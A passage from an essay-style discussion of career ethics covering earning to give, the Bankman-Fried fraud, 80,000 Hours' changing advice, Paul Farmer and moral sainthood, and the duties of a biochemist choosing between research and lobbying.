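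The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell suggested a better boundary between reprehensible and controversial careers in a comment. Reprehensible careers involve acts that are wrong in themselves, such as grave violations of people's rights, and replaceability cannot excuse these. Controversial careers do harm only indirectly and in certain circumstances, so it makes sense to ask what would have happened otherwise. The author replied with the example of ten hitmen who each give the victim a dose of poison too small to kill him on its own. Their job is surely reprehensible, but the example does little to weaken Chappell's proposal, since each of the ten takes part in a deliberate killing. The hard cases are those where a company knowingly does serious harm without aiming at it, for example by selling unsuspecting customers a product it knows is dangerous.

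### Can the giver stay the same person?

MacAskill discusses three risks. Sophie might fail to get a lucrative job, she might find the work so unpleasant that she burns out, or her colleagues might change her values so that she keeps the money. He suggests that she could join a community of other givers, visit the projects she funds, announce her plans so publicly that abandoning them would be embarrassing, or sign a legally binding deed to give. He also thinks she could try a lucrative job for a year or two and move to a charity if it went badly.

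A trial of this kind would reveal burnout fairly quickly, but corruption takes longer to show. Someone whose values change over ten years may not notice the change, and by then she may have a mortgage and school fees that make a charity salary seem impossible. MacAskill adds that these risks would favour charity work only because some young people have weak wills, and that this is not why people usually admire charity work. That may be so, but Sophie is deciding what to do, and she should take account of how she is likely to behave. In the calculation above, giving for only 10 years out of 40 cut the ratio from 40 to 10.

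When 80,000 Hours began, it was very worried that people who planned to give would not do so. It reports that many have kept to their plans over ten years, but it does not say how many have not. It is more concerned about people who become extremely rich, because they may be tempted to act unethically to protect their fortune. It considers this a minor problem for accountants, engineers and private tutors.

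### Giving within a system that needs changing

Another objection is that donors treat the symptoms of unjust institutions and leave the institutions alone. MacAskill accepts that his argument works only because the richest tenth of people receive more than half of the world's income and do not redistribute it. He says that acting on his conclusion is meant to help bring about a world in which the conclusion would no longer be true. He also thinks that money can support almost any cause, including anti-capitalism, and gives Engels as an example.

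Graduates who take lucrative jobs in order to give need not favour charity over reform, since they can pay for campaigns, research and lobbying. But money cannot buy everything a campaign needs. It needs members who will vote, strike or testify, and it may need someone inside a ministry to draft the law. A well-paid job can also restrict what a person can say in public. Another problem is that large donors can set a movement's priorities without answering to its members. 80,000 Hours concedes that taking a high-paying job might signal support for a bad system, but adds that giving away half of one's income signals dissatisfaction with the results.

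### Sam Bankman-Fried

Sam Bankman-Fried was a physics student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when MacAskill told him about earning to give over lunch in 2012. He had been interested in working for animal welfare, but he took a job at the trading firm Jane Street instead and gave away about half of his pay. In 2017 he founded a cryptocurrency trading firm, Alameda Research, and in 2019 he founded FTX, an exchange where customers could buy and sell cryptocurrencies. By September 2022 his philanthropic Future Fund had committed about $160 million in grants and investments. 80,000 Hours featured him in its article on earning to give.

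FTX collapsed two months later. Bankman-Fried had told customers that their money was safe while moving billions of dollars of it to Alameda, where he spent it on investments, property and political donations. A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Kaplan put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders, as Neumeister (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*.

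In April 2026 a federal judge refused Sam Bankman-Fried a new trial. According to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026), he applied for a presidential pardon in June, the same week the appeals court upheld his conviction. Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction* reports that he then petitioned the Supreme Court to decide whether evidence about victims' losses belongs in fraud trials and whether an order to forfeit $11 billion is constitutional.

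His defence is that the investments were sound and would have covered what he took. Some did very well. White, who writes a newsletter, notes that FTX's stake in the AI company Anthropic rose greatly in value after the collapse and helped to repay customers. Slashdot's *Sam Bankman-Fried, Former Crypto Billionaire, Appeals His Conviction* (2026) quotes a CNN report in which one of Bankman-Fried's lawyers says the victims did not lose money. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026) reports that the appeals court rejected this defence, ruling that he defrauded customers as soon as he moved their money, however strongly he believed he could return it.

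The moral point is similar. Customers had agreed to let FTX hold their money, but not to let its founder gamble with it. Even if the gamble had turned out well for them, or for the charities he supported, he would still have acted without their consent.

Bankman-Fried's case does not refute the Weak Claim, because fraud is not a morally innocuous career. It also does not meet the conditions of the Strong Claim. An honest person in his place would have left his customers' money alone, so they were worse off than they would have been with a replacement, and he took the money on purpose. One billionaire is also poor evidence of how engineers who give away a third of their salaries usually behave.

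But MacAskill's conditions restrain only people who apply them honestly, and someone with billions of dollars at stake may not. The case also shows a danger in judging a very risky career by its average result. Suppose a founder has a 1 per cent chance of making a fortune and giving away $1 billion. On average she gives $10 million, while Sophie gives $4 million over 40 years at $100,000 a year. The founder's plan looks better even though she will probably give nothing. Now suppose that one such fortune in ten ends in losses like FTX's, about $11 billion. The average loss is 0.001 × $11 billion, or $11 million, so the plan does more harm than good on average. These probabilities are invented, but they show that a rare disaster can outweigh the benefit, and a founder who is sure of her good intentions will probably leave that disaster out of her calculation.

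### From donations to problems, fit and skills

MacAskill and Todd founded 80,000 Hours, originally called High Impact Careers, in 2011. In *Against the common-sense view of ethical careers*, an early version of the paper on Sophie, MacAskill (2011) already allowed that influencing other people could sometimes do more good than giving. In its first years, though, the organisation became known mainly for earning to give.

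In 2015 MacAskill wrote that only a "small proportion" of people should take a lucrative job in order to give over the long term. *If you want to do the most good* reports that he admitted pushing the idea so heavily partly as "a marketing strategy". His main reason for the change was that organisations in effective altruism, the movement that seeks the most effective ways to help others, were shorter of talented people than of money. The post's author found it puzzling that he did not mention the harm done by finance.

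This does not strictly contradict the Weak Claim, which compares giving only with working for a charity. There are many other ways to do good, and from about 2015 80,000 Hours put more emphasis on research, advocacy and government policy. Its method now begins with choosing a large problem that few people are working on, then finding a way to help that suits the reader. Personal fit, which 80,000 Hours defines as the chance to excel, matters because someone who is very good at a job may achieve much more than someone merely competent. A person early in her career should also build skills that she can use if she changes her mind.

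Fit is not the same as passion. According to *80,000 Hours*, an online encyclopedia article, the organisation argues that most people's passions lie in fields with few jobs, such as sport and the arts, and that passion usually grows as people become good at meaningful work. Todd argued similarly in an EconTalk interview (2026), and said that higher pay does little for happiness.

The rule on harm has changed most. In March 2012, while MacAskill was defending the Strong Claim, 80,000 Hours published a post on replaceability and work in unethical industries. It now recommends earning to give only in jobs that are neutral or good for society. It advises against taking a harmful job to donate, even for someone who thinks the donations would outweigh the harm, and warns readers who believe they are exceptions that they almost certainly are not. This is a rule of thumb about human judgement, so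 the Strong Claim could still be true in principle. But if people can rarely tell when MacAskill's conditions hold, the claim should seldom guide their choices.

The choice of problem has narrowed as well. In *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), 80,000 Hours announced that it would concentrate on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of work, because it thought companies could plausibly build it within a decade. 80,000 Hours (2026) describes dangers from advanced AI, including systems that seek power and extreme concentrations of power among people, as the world's most pressing problems "by a considerable margin". The organisation kept its older advice online, and its website still lists earning to give among its top career paths.

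Readers who doubt this ranking can still apply the method to a different problem. The change also supports one of MacAskill's original arguments. A graduate who followed the organisation's thinking in 2012 by giving to global health could redirect her donations in 2025 without changing careers, while one who had trained as a tropical doctor would have needed a new career.

### Bregman's appeal to ambition

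In *Moral Ambition* (2025), the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman gives much the same graduates nearly the opposite advice. He thinks far too many talented people spend their careers in consultancy, finance and corporate law, doing work that contributes little, and he wants them to leave and work on serious problems. He co-founded the School for Moral Ambition, which supports people who make such a change.

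MacAskill tries to persuade Sophie with a calculation, whereas Bregman relies more on admiration for people such as Thomas Clarkson, who gave up a likely career in the Church of England to campaign against the slave trade. Clarkson travelled thousands of miles collecting evidence from sailors and helped build a mass movement. A rich sympathiser could have paid for his travel but would have found it hard to hire someone with his determination. The argument from fungible money is weakest here, because Sophie's donations can fund a post without producing anyone capable of filling it.

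Stories like Clarkson's are poor evidence of how often campaigners succeed, since historians seldom write about those who gave up good careers and achieved nothing. A corporate lawyer who resigns to start a charity may turn out to be an average organiser, and she will no longer have much money to give. Before resigning, she could ask a campaign she admires whether it would rather have her work or a third of her salary. If it wants her work, Bregman's advice is probably right for her.

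## The doctor who gives a whole life to the poor

Paul Farmer was an American doctor and anthropologist who began treating the poor in Haiti as a student and never stopped. He also gave away most of his salary. Few careers better fit the idea of a saintly one, since he devoted almost all of his working life to helping others, at great personal sacrifice. His example raises the questions of whether anyone should want to live like that, and how much other people can fairly expect of themselves once they know that he did.

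### What Farmer did and what it cost

According to Harvard Medical School's *Paul E. Farmer* (2025), the poverty and lack of medical care Farmer saw on visits to Haiti shocked him. In 1984, while still a medical student, he co-founded Zanmi Lasante, a medical organisation in the countryside. Its money came through Partners In Health, the Boston charity he started with several friends.

Kidder reports in his 2003 biography, *Mountains Beyond Mountains*, that Zanmi Lasante treated about 175,000 people in 1999 for $1.5 million, half of it in donated drugs. Kidder's local hospital in Massachusetts treated about as many for $60 million. The cost per patient was roughly $9 at Zanmi Lasante and $340 at the hospital, though the two places did not offer the same care. Zanmi Lasante cured an ordinary case of tuberculosis for about a hundredth of the American price. Tuberculosis killed more Haitian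 adults than any other disease, but nobody in the clinic's service area had died of it since 1988.

Farmer also gave poor Haitians the new HIV drugs, at about $5,000 per patient a year, when almost nobody in poor countries could get them. The World Health Organization feared that people who could not read would not know when to take their pills. Farmer responded with a chart based on the position of the sun, according to the Associated Press' *Dr. Paul Farmer, humanitarian and Partners in Health co-founder, dies at 62* (2022). He hired people to hike to patients' homes and check that they had food, water and medicine.

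Harvard Medical School credits Farmer and his colleagues with the first conclusive proof that such treatment could work as well in very poor places as in rich ones. Fewer than 50,000 Africans who needed HIV drugs were getting them in 2000, and more than 27 million people were on treatment when he died. Many governments and campaigners share the credit for that. But replaceability removed much less of Farmer's effect than of the British doctor's, because nobody was waiting to take his place. Lewis's curve also implies that one more doctor saves about 1,300 healthy years annually in a country with 10 doctors per 100,000 people, compared with five in Britain. Poor countries lack much besides doctors, so the real figure must be far lower, but there would still be a gap even if the estimate were very far off.

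Farmer earned about $125,000 a year from Harvard and a Boston hospital. The charity's bookkeeper cashed his cheques, paid his bills and his mother's mortgage, and put the rest into the charity's funds. He also gave away a $220,000 prize. He told Kidder that he slept about four hours a night. His wife, Didi Bertrand, spent the academic year in Paris with their small daughter while Bertrand finished her studies. When friends said he should see more of his family, he replied that he had no patients in Paris. Kidder thought Farmer obviously missed them, and Farmer phoned them at least once a day when he was in Haiti.

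Farmer later helped start hospitals in Rwanda and a medical school, as WHYY's *Global health champion Dr. Paul Farmer has died* reports. He was teaching there when he died in his sleep in February 2022, aged 62, leaving his wife and three children.

The burden on his family is harder to judge. *The heart of charity*, a Christian Science Monitor review of the biography, complains that his wife remains a "shadowy figure" in it. She may have accepted the arrangement, but their two-year-old daughter was too young to agree to it. A child's claim on her father is also a moral reason, so Farmer was not simply giving up non-moral goods for moral ones.

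### Wolf's two saints

The best-known argument against wanting such a life is in Susan Wolf's *Moral Saints* (1982). She defines a moral saint as "a person whose every action is as morally good as possible", and says she is glad that neither she nor the people she cares about most are saints.

Wolf describes two kinds of moral saint. The Loving Saint is happy when other people are, so he gives gladly. The Rational Saint wants what most people want, but gives it up because he thinks morality matters more. Wolf finds both disturbing. If the Loving Saint can cancel a fishing trip without regret, she doubts that he ever loved fishing. The Rational Saint may love it, but she suspects him of self-hatred or a fear of damnation.

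Part of her argument is that someone who spends every hour feeding the hungry has no time to read Victorian novels, play the oboe or improve his backhand. Other good things conflict with sainthood more directly. She thinks sarcastic wit requires a resigned attitude to people's faults, while a saint has to look for the best in people. A saint also couldn't justify the labour that goes into an elaborate pâté when the same labour could help someone in need.

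An Olympic swimmer also gives up a great deal, but her passion for swimming is one desire that happens to be stronger than the rest. Wolf argues that the wish to be as good as possible ranks above a person's other desires and determines which of them the person may keep. A saint can play golf if the game will secure a large donation to Oxfam, but his skill is then a happy accident that he cannot cultivate for its own sake.

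Wolf grants that people dislike saints partly because saints make them feel guilty. But she thinks saints also lack some qualities that people *ought* to admire, such as the skill of a great chef or comedian. If it is good for people to strive for such qualities, it is good for some people not to be saints.

Wolf makes this judgement from what she calls the point of view of individual perfection, from which we consider what kinds of life are good and what kind of person it would be good to be. From the moral point of view, each person is only one among many who equally deserve the good things in life. The perfectionist point of view concerns the individual's own good, but it differs from self-interest because it involves judging which interests are worth having. The Loving Saint gets what he wants whenever he helps someone, so sainthood suits him, but Wolf still thinks some parents would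 have reason to be sorry if their child became like him.

She does not deny that Mother Teresa was morally better than Jane Austen, but she rejects the idea that it is always better to be morally better. She also doubts that anyone could construct a rule for how much weight morality should get. A student who would rather run a fine restaurant than a rural clinic therefore has a positive reason for her choice, not just an excuse.

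This argument counts against a helpful career only if the career consumes the rest of life, as Farmer's very nearly did. Wolf's saint is perfect in every action, whereas a career need only take up working hours. A doctor could treat the poor for forty hours a week and play the oboe on Sundays.

### Carbonell's reply

Vanessa Carbonell (2009), in *What Moral Saints Look Like*, presents Farmer as a counter-example. He was funny and often sarcastic. When a patient paid him with unpasteurised milk in a dirty bottle, he thanked her warmly in Creole, then joked in English that he could hardly wait to try it. He called his patients "the shafted" and announced that one of his speeches would explain why life sucks. But he fought to treat people whom the health authorities had given up on. Adams (1984), in *Saints*, had already objected that religious saints were not bland either, and that many of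 them gave offence by being very truthful instead of very nice.

Carbonell also argues that a bland saint would be bad at helping people. If he is patient with everyone, including officials who hold up a shipment of drugs, fewer sick people will get treatment. But if he is patient only with people who deserve it, his patience does not make him dull. And if he never allows himself any pleasure, he will probably burn out and help nobody.

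Carbonell explains why saints sound tiresome by distinguishing two ways to care about doing right. A person can care about morality as such (*de dicto*) or about the things that make an act right, such as a child's recovery from tuberculosis (*de re*). Someone preoccupied with his own goodness is poor company, but few people object to a doctor who is preoccupied with tuberculosis. Carbonell thinks Wolf gave her saint the first kind of motive. This may well explain much of the dislike, but a doctor who thinks only of his patients still has no more time to play the oboe than one who thinks only of his duty.

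As for personal projects, Carbonell admits that Farmer had few hobbies, though his work gave him travel, languages and the study of religion. He also had a garden around his house in Haiti, where Kidder counted about forty species. One night Farmer put down a stack of medical studies to show him round it. According to the Catholic Review, Farmer put together a bouquet for a terminally ill patient the weekend before he died. Wolf could call the bouquet a happy accident, since his love of flowers served a patient. But the garden tour, unless it helped him to work, was a small lapse from sainthood as she defines it, and it is one of the things that make him likeable.

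### What one admired man can show

Farmer would refute Wolf's claim if she meant that anyone extraordinarily good must be dull, but not if she meant only the morally perfect, because he was not perfect. Carbonell concedes that many of her criticisms may fail if a saint is someone who responds to non-moral reasons only when this helps, or at least does not hinder, his response to moral ones. Nobody as interesting as Farmer could meet that standard. Carbonell doubts that Wolf had it in mind, since people who ask how to live are choosing among human lives. But Wolf's remarks about happy accidents suggest that she meant something close to it.

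A person choosing a career needs to know how much else a life loses as it becomes more devoted to helping others. Farmer's case cannot settle that, because it is only one case and not a typical one. He raised money partly by charm, and a journalist chose to spend months with him. An equally devoted doctor with no sense of humour would probably not have inspired a bestselling book.

Farmer's life also contains some evidence for Wolf, though not for the charge of blandness. The Los Angeles Times' *A crusade to heal the world*, a more critical review of the biography, recounts his shock at finding that he loved his own baby more than a Haitian peasant's stillborn child. He called this "a failure of empathy". Most people would think it a failure not to love his daughter more. The incident shows a moral ideal interfering with the kind of attachment that Wolf, like Bernard Williams, wanted to protect,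 although Farmer's attachment survived.

### How the best life can fail to be required

Most people would say that Farmer's career was morally better than theirs and that they did nothing wrong by choosing their own. *What We Know and What We Owe* (Carbonell, 2013) calls the principle behind this judgment Life Path Freedom. It holds that nobody is morally required to pursue the morally best career available to her, which applies the idea of supererogation to a whole working life. The principle is weak, because it allows that she may have very good reason to choose the best career, that others may criticise her for choosing a worse one, and that she may be required to choose one that is at least minimally decent.

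The doctor's life can be the morally best one without being required of her. Ranking it highest only compares it with other lives. If it were required, other people would be entitled to demand it of her and blame her for refusing. Carbonell (2012), in *The Ratcheting-Up Effect*, holds that nobody may demand an unreasonable sacrifice. A man may not refuse to save a life because he would have to give up his milkshake, but he need not risk his own life to save someone else's tooth.

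Carbonell argues that Farmer's love of his work does not mean he sacrificed little, because a loss can be a sacrifice even when something better replaces it. A gymnast who gives up an ordinary childhood for medals has still lost that childhood, even if her life is better overall. Farmer likewise lost evenings with his daughter, however much he enjoyed curing patients.

This seems right, but it makes sacrifices very common. If Farmer had moved to Paris, he would have lost his patients and the satisfaction of curing them. We then need to know when a sacrifice is unreasonable, and Carbonell says only that it must be significant relative to what is at stake, which in Haiti was people's lives. That is one reason some philosophers doubt that people are free to choose the less helpful of two careers.

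Wolf defends supererogation differently. She argues that even from the moral point of view, we have reason to want people to live lives that are good in non-moral ways, so any plausible moral theory must leave room for such lives. But she dislikes the word "permitted" because it suggests that people must ask permission to live as they do.

A career can carry duties even if nobody was obliged to choose it. Nobody could have demanded that Farmer treat AIDS in rural Haiti, but once he had started a patient on drugs that had to be taken without fail, he could not simply go home. Carbonell argues that knowledge and skill create obligations too. She imagines a nursing-home aide who wants to leave and play online poker for a living. He obviously has to finish his shift and support his children, but it is harder to say whether he must also keep using what he has learned. She concludes that people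 may choose a career that is less than the best, but that they are less free to abandon one once they have acquired its expertise. If she is right, someone like Farmer is freer to decline such work at the start than to leave it later.

### Do saints raise the standard for everyone else?

Farmer did not regard his work as optional. He told Kidder that "if I don't work this hard, someone will die who doesn't have to". Carbonell notes that people who rescued Jews during the Second World War often said that they had only done their duty. Observers disagree, but she suggests that the rescuers may know something about sacrifice that observers do not. She argues as follows:

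1. A moral obligation is something that people can reasonably demand of one another.
2. They cannot reasonably demand what a person could reasonably believe to be too great a sacrifice.
3. Learning about moral saints can change what it is reasonable to believe about sacrifice.
4. So learning about moral saints can increase a person's obligations.

The second step makes obligations depend on evidence. Carbonell thinks parents in 1650 had no duty to keep tobacco smoke away from their children, because nobody could have known it was harmful. Others would say these parents had the duty but also had an excuse. She answers that even on this view, saints would increase what people can be blamed for.

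She does not conclude that everyone must live like Farmer. Suppose a donor who gives $100 a year to global health reads about Farmer and learns that a person can give up almost everything without being miserable. Giving up much less than he did must be a smaller sacrifice, so $1,000 or even $5,000 a year begins to look bearable. Somewhere between the donor's life and Farmer's, there is a larger sacrifice that the donor can no longer call unreasonable.

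Carbonell believes that exceptional people reveal more about ordinary capacities because they are so different from the rest of us. The obvious objection is that they reveal little, and the philosopher A. I. Melden thought saints so different that we cannot even aspire to be like them. But the donor already knows what giving another $400 would be like, whereas she may have thought a life like Farmer's impossible. Carbonell compares him to an ultramarathon runner. People who hear of a 100-mile race don't decide that they must run one, but they may decide that they can run further than they thought.

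The comparison supports the objection at least as much. Someone who runs 100 miles shows that some people can, but a woman with bad knees can't infer from this that she could run ten. Farmer's ability to practise medicine on four hours' sleep may be just as rare. We also hear mostly about the people who coped, just as we hear mostly about campaigners who succeeded, like Clarkson. Evidence can also reduce obligations. If doctors who take such posts usually lose their marriages, it is more reasonable to think the sacrifice too great. Farmer's example does remove the excuse that a life of this kind is bound to be wretched, but it doesn't show how much a particular person could bear.

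Farmer's colleagues are better evidence. Partners In Health has 17,000 staff in twelve countries, including 11,000 community health workers, and they cannot all be as unusual as its founder. A young doctor considering a post in a rural clinic could ask them how long people stay, how often they see their families and why others have left. If most of them manage the work on a regular salary, with time at home, she can do much of the good Farmer did without living as he did, and "I'm no saint" is a poor reason to turn the post down.

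## The biochemist who prefers the less useful job

Gina is about to finish a master's degree in biochemistry and has two job offers. Urban University wants her to do basic research in immunology, which might one day lead to treatments for diseases that are unpleasant but not life-threatening. This offer tempts her because she enjoys laboratory work. ChemStart, a company that has patented a drug for premature babies, wants her to lobby government officials to approve it. The drug helps babies fight infections without antibiotics, which weaken their immune systems over time, and it could prolong the lives of hundreds of children a year. Gina would do no research at ChemStart because the drug has already been invented. The executives want her because she communicated well at her interview.

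Cholbi uses Gina's case to test what he calls the maximalist view, which holds that people must choose, among careers and jobs that are not wrong in themselves, the one that does the most good. On this view, Gina must work for ChemStart. She would not have to live as Paul Farmer did, but she would spend her days talking to officials instead of working at a bench. Cholbi thinks it would be admirable of her to accept but not wrong to refuse. (What she should do once her own interests count as well is a separate question.)

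### Three arguments for the useful job

Norman Care argued in a 1984 article, "Career Choice", that people like Gina should put service to others before their own fulfilment. Kovac (2007), in *Moral Rules, Moral Ideals, and Use-Inspired Research*, sets out the argument from Care's later books, where Care called his position shared-fate individualism:

1. Much of the world's population is destitute, other people live vastly better, and existing efforts to help are inadequate.
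2. People's needs for food, shelter and medical care have moral force in themselves, and someone must meet them whatever the cost.
3. All people, including future generations, belong to one moral community, so these needs make a claim on everyone who can help.
4. Choosing a career is one of the main decisions through which people can help.
5. So people who are in a position to help must put service ahead of self-realisation when they choose a career.

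This is weaker than the maximalist view, because a career of service need not be the one that does the most good. Care also thought the conclusion depended on the state of the world. If everyone could pursue their own projects, or if institutions dealt effectively with deprivation, people would be freer to choose the careers they want.

The third step is the doubtful one. Kovac accepts Care's conclusion but admits that Care never completely justified his position. The affluent may owe help to the destitute without having to provide it through their work. For example, Gina could take the university job and give away a tenth of her salary. Care would need to show that donating in this way is not enough.

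Kovac, a chemist, treats the requirement as an ideal that scientists do nothing wrong by failing to meet. His reasons are mostly practical. A scientist who thinks only of service may lose the funding she needs to do anything useful, her training limits the problems she can work on, and technology developed for the rich sometimes helps the poor. These are good reasons for a scientist to look after her career, but they do not show that Gina may choose the laboratory simply because she likes it there.

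Unger (1996) asks for more in *Living High and Letting Die*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond, even if a rescue attempt has only a 50 per cent chance of success, and it can be wrong to refuse vital help that costs a great deal.
2. It is just as wrong to let distant children die when we could save them by giving money.
3. Many well-off people could save more children by taking better-paid work that they enjoy less and donating most of the income, and they would still be modestly well off.
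4. So it is seriously wrong for them to keep their present jobs.

Unger's example is a professor of corporate law who could earn far more at a leading firm. He also tells philosophers who are not yet well established to look for jobs in better-paid fields. An older philosopher might be allowed to stay in philosophy, but would have to give up metaphysics for socially useful work in applied ethics. Unger estimated that $10,000 would save at least 40 toddlers, or $250 each. Jeff Kaufman later used a figure of $5,000 for his own donations. Unger did not think much depended on the number. A lawyer who gives $100,000 a year would save 400 children at Unger's figure and 20 at Kaufman's, which is still a great many.

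Unger would also want Gina to turn down both offers and take a third job if it paid enough for her to save more children by donating than by lobbying.

Someone who pulls a child from a pond can go home afterwards, but the law professor would have to give up fulfilling work until she retires. Unger accepts that morality can demand this much. He says that healthy, well-off people must keep giving until further sacrifice would no longer reduce serious suffering, and that someone forced to choose between her own life and the lives of two children must give up her own. He admits that hardly anyone, himself included, will come close to meeting this standard. A standard can be correct even if people fail to meet it, but a reader who finds the conclusion incredible has some reason to doubt that all of the premises are true.

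Such a reader still has to say what entitles her to put her own projects first. Buss (2006), in *Needs (Someone Else’s), Projects (My Own), and Reasons*, asks what could entitle her to keep a career that does little for others when another would do far more. As Carbonell describes it, the challenge comes to this:

1. Most people believe that someone in a minimally helpful career does not have to move to a more helpful one.
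2. This belief lets people put their own projects ahead of other people's needs, so it requires a deep justification.
3. Philosophers have not provided an adequate one.
4. So there is reason to doubt that the belief is true.

Kagan (1982) made a similar complaint about limits on morality in general. He said that most philosophers permit people to do less than the best without defending that permission, and that intuitions alone do not justify it. The challenge is fair, but it does not show that Gina must take the ChemStart job. Someone may yet find a justification, and defenders of the maximalist view also have to explain why the amount of good a job does should determine what she must do.

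Murphy and Driver (2007), in *The moral demands of affluence*, discuss one possible justification. We normally save a life so that the person can have friendships, projects and other things that make life worth living. If it were wrong for Gina to pursue such things, it is hard to see why she should help the babies grow up to pursue them. This is a good argument against the view that people should give up everything for others, but it gives less support to Gina's choice. She can have friends and hobbies while working for ChemStart, and she might reasonably want the babies to grow up even if some of them will have to take jobs they don't enjoy.

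### Is a career like a marriage?

Cholbi's own justification is that some choices determine who we are and who we will become. He calls these identity-based, and his main example is marriage. Stella adores Truman and asks him to marry her, and her family and their friends are hoping for the match. Truman doesn't care for her enough, and the marriage would devastate him, but his refusal will devastate far more people. Yet nobody thinks he has to accept. Cholbi argues that we may choose a career largely on the same basis, because our work shapes us at least as much as our spouse does.

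He supports the comparison with Care's remark, in a 1984 article, that "one may be, in important part, one's career." But Care still thought that people should put service first. The two views are consistent, because a choice's effect on someone's life explains why it matters to her but doesn't show that it matters more than other people's survival.

The analogy has other weaknesses. Stella wants Truman to want her, so a marriage without love would do her little good, whereas a baby benefits from an approved drug whether or not the lobbyist enjoyed her work. People also disapprove of marrying for money but not of taking a job for money. And nobody dies if Truman disappoints Stella. If a billionaire promised to save 300 babies a year for as long as Truman stayed married to her, Truman might still be entitled to refuse, but this would no longer be obvious. Cholbi needs it to be obvious to draw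 any conclusion about Gina from the case.

The analogy does support the narrower claim that other people have no right to assign Gina a career, just as Stella's relatives have no right to marry Truman off. But people can have duties that nobody may force them to perform. For example, a man may have a duty to visit his dying father, even though it would be wrong to drag him there.

It is also unclear whether the argument applies to Gina. Cholbi makes it about careers, meaning lines of work, and treats her offers as two jobs within one career. If he is right, her choice affects her identity less than the analogy suggests. Lobbying may well seem a different career to someone who trained for the laboratory. If it is one, the analogy applies, but on Cholbi's view she would be largely free to choose, and his further arguments about her would be unnecessary.

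### Endless offers and other applicants

One of those further arguments is that the demand on Gina would never end. Suppose she joins ChemStart, officials approve the drug, and she hopes to return to the laboratory. By then ChemStart or a competitor will probably have another life-saving drug that needs a lobbyist. On the maximalist view she must take that job too, and the one after it.

This is a serious objection to the maximalist view, but it does not show that Gina may refuse the first offer. Someone whom charities ask for money every day can refuse many requests without being entitled to refuse them all. Cholbi says that Gina could reasonably decline *some* of these opportunities, and that it might be reasonable to require her to accept if she would only ever have to do it once. His argument therefore leaves room for a compromise in which she lobbies for three years and then returns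 to research. She would need to find out whether a laboratory would still hire her afterwards.

Cholbi also points out that several of Gina's classmates could do the lobbying, and asks why she should have to do it rather than one of them. This matters, but a maximalist can agree. What counts on the maximalist view is the difference Gina makes, and that depends on who would replace her. Suppose the drug would save 300 babies a year once approved:

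- If a classmate would do equally well, Gina's refusal costs no lives.
- If Gina would win approval three months sooner, her refusal costs about 75 lives.
- If the post would stay empty and delay approval by a year, her refusal costs 300.

In the first case, a maximalist would probably tell Gina to take the university job, assuming she would do at least a little more good there than whoever else the university might hire. So the availability of other applicants is not an objection to the maximalist view. It also matters whether other applicants would take the job, not only whether they could. Cholbi says ChemStart can turn to any number of qualified people, but the executives chose Gina for a talent her classmates may not share.

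### When the useful job is also better for the worker

Cholbi's arguments rely on the burden the useful job would place on Gina. Pummer's *Compensated Altruism and Moral Autonomy* argues that people may sometimes turn down a useful career even when it would be better for them too. Suppose someone could spend decades in medicine or in music and would enjoy them equally. Medicine pays much more, so she would be better off overall as a doctor, and she would save many lives. Pummer thinks she may still choose music.

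To explain this, he distinguishes two kinds of reason. A requiring reason, such as a stranger's being in danger, helps to make an act obligatory. A permitting reason can make it permissible to refrain from an act without making it obligatory to refrain. If someone could save a stranger only by losing both arms, that loss would make it permissible for her to refuse. But the musician would lose nothing overall by becoming a doctor, so her permission not to become one must come from something else.

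A preference for music is not enough to make the choice permissible. Someone who can save a stranger from a falling boulder by pressing a button may not refuse just because she would rather not press it. Pummer proposes the Feature Choice View, which says that, as long as nobody's rights are at stake, a person has a permitting reason to choose between options that differ in their valuable features, such as creativity and wealth. The reason is stronger the more the options differ, and the more she favours the features of the one she chooses. A trivial difference cannot produce a strong permitting reason, however much she cares about it.

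To show this, Pummer imagines two careers that are identical except that the worker wears red-tinted glasses in one and green-tinted glasses in the other. She doesn't mind which she wears, but the green career would save many lives. He thinks she must choose the green career, even though decades of her life are at stake.

On this view, Gina has a strong permission to choose the university, because discovering how the immune system works is very different from persuading officials. If both employers offered her the same laboratory work and only ChemStart's would save babies, her permission would be weak or would disappear. The same test raises a doubt about whether the optician may choose the city over the country town. With equal pay and hours, she seemed to do nothing wrong by taking the city job. But if she is indifferent between city and country life, Pummer's view suggests that she must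 take the job in the country town, where people need her.

This account is better than the marriage analogy because it explains why the content of the work matters and why Gina can say things on her own behalf that others cannot say for her. Pummer imagines someone driving to an interview for a career in music who could save a life by giving $1 to charity, but only if she slowed down and missed the interview. He thinks she may drive on. But he thinks that if she were driving a stranger to his interview, she would have to slow down and donate, even if she mildly preferred that he become a musician. The permission mainly protects people's freedom to shape their own lives.

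Pummer does not say how to measure the difference between two careers, or how large it must be to outweigh hundreds of deaths. His verdict is also less convincing when the useful work is temporary. In another of his cases, a musician could spend two years setting up a company that delivers medicine in developing countries. She would not enjoy it, but she would save many lives, make a lot of money and be able to return to music. Pummer thinks she is permitted to refuse, although he allows that she might have to accept if the work would make her life very much better. Many people would think she should accept anyway, because she would give up only two years of a long career.

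Pummer's view does not fully answer Buss either. He mentions that such a permission could rest on people's rights over their own bodies and possessions, or on the value of being able to choose among several morally permissible options, but he defends neither idea. A parent whose baby died waiting for the drug could still ask why Gina's freedom to choose between two kinds of work should count for so much.

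### What Gina owes if nobody else helps

Cholbi's alternative to the maximalist view is the fair share view. He thinks people have a collective obligation to improve the world, and that each person must do only the part that would be theirs if everyone contributed. Gina would do her share at the university, provided its research leads to promising treatments. People who have led happy and prosperous lives, or have benefited from just institutions, probably owe more than people whom society has wronged. Cholbi doesn't say how much anyone owes, but Gina, with a good degree and two job offers, probably owes more than most.

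He draws on Murphy (1993), who proposed a "compliance condition" in *The demands of beneficence*, under which a principle about doing good should not demand more of a person when she expects others to do less. *Give Till It Hurts?* quotes Murphy asking why he should "have to do more just because others won’t" do what they ought to.

Suppose that getting the drug approved will take 1,000 hours of volunteer work and that 100 biochemists could each do some of it:

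| Biochemists who help | Hours each must work on the maximalist view | Hours each must work under Murphy's condition | Hours of work left undone under Murphy's condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 50 | 20 | 10 | 500 |
| 20 | 50 | 10 | 800 |

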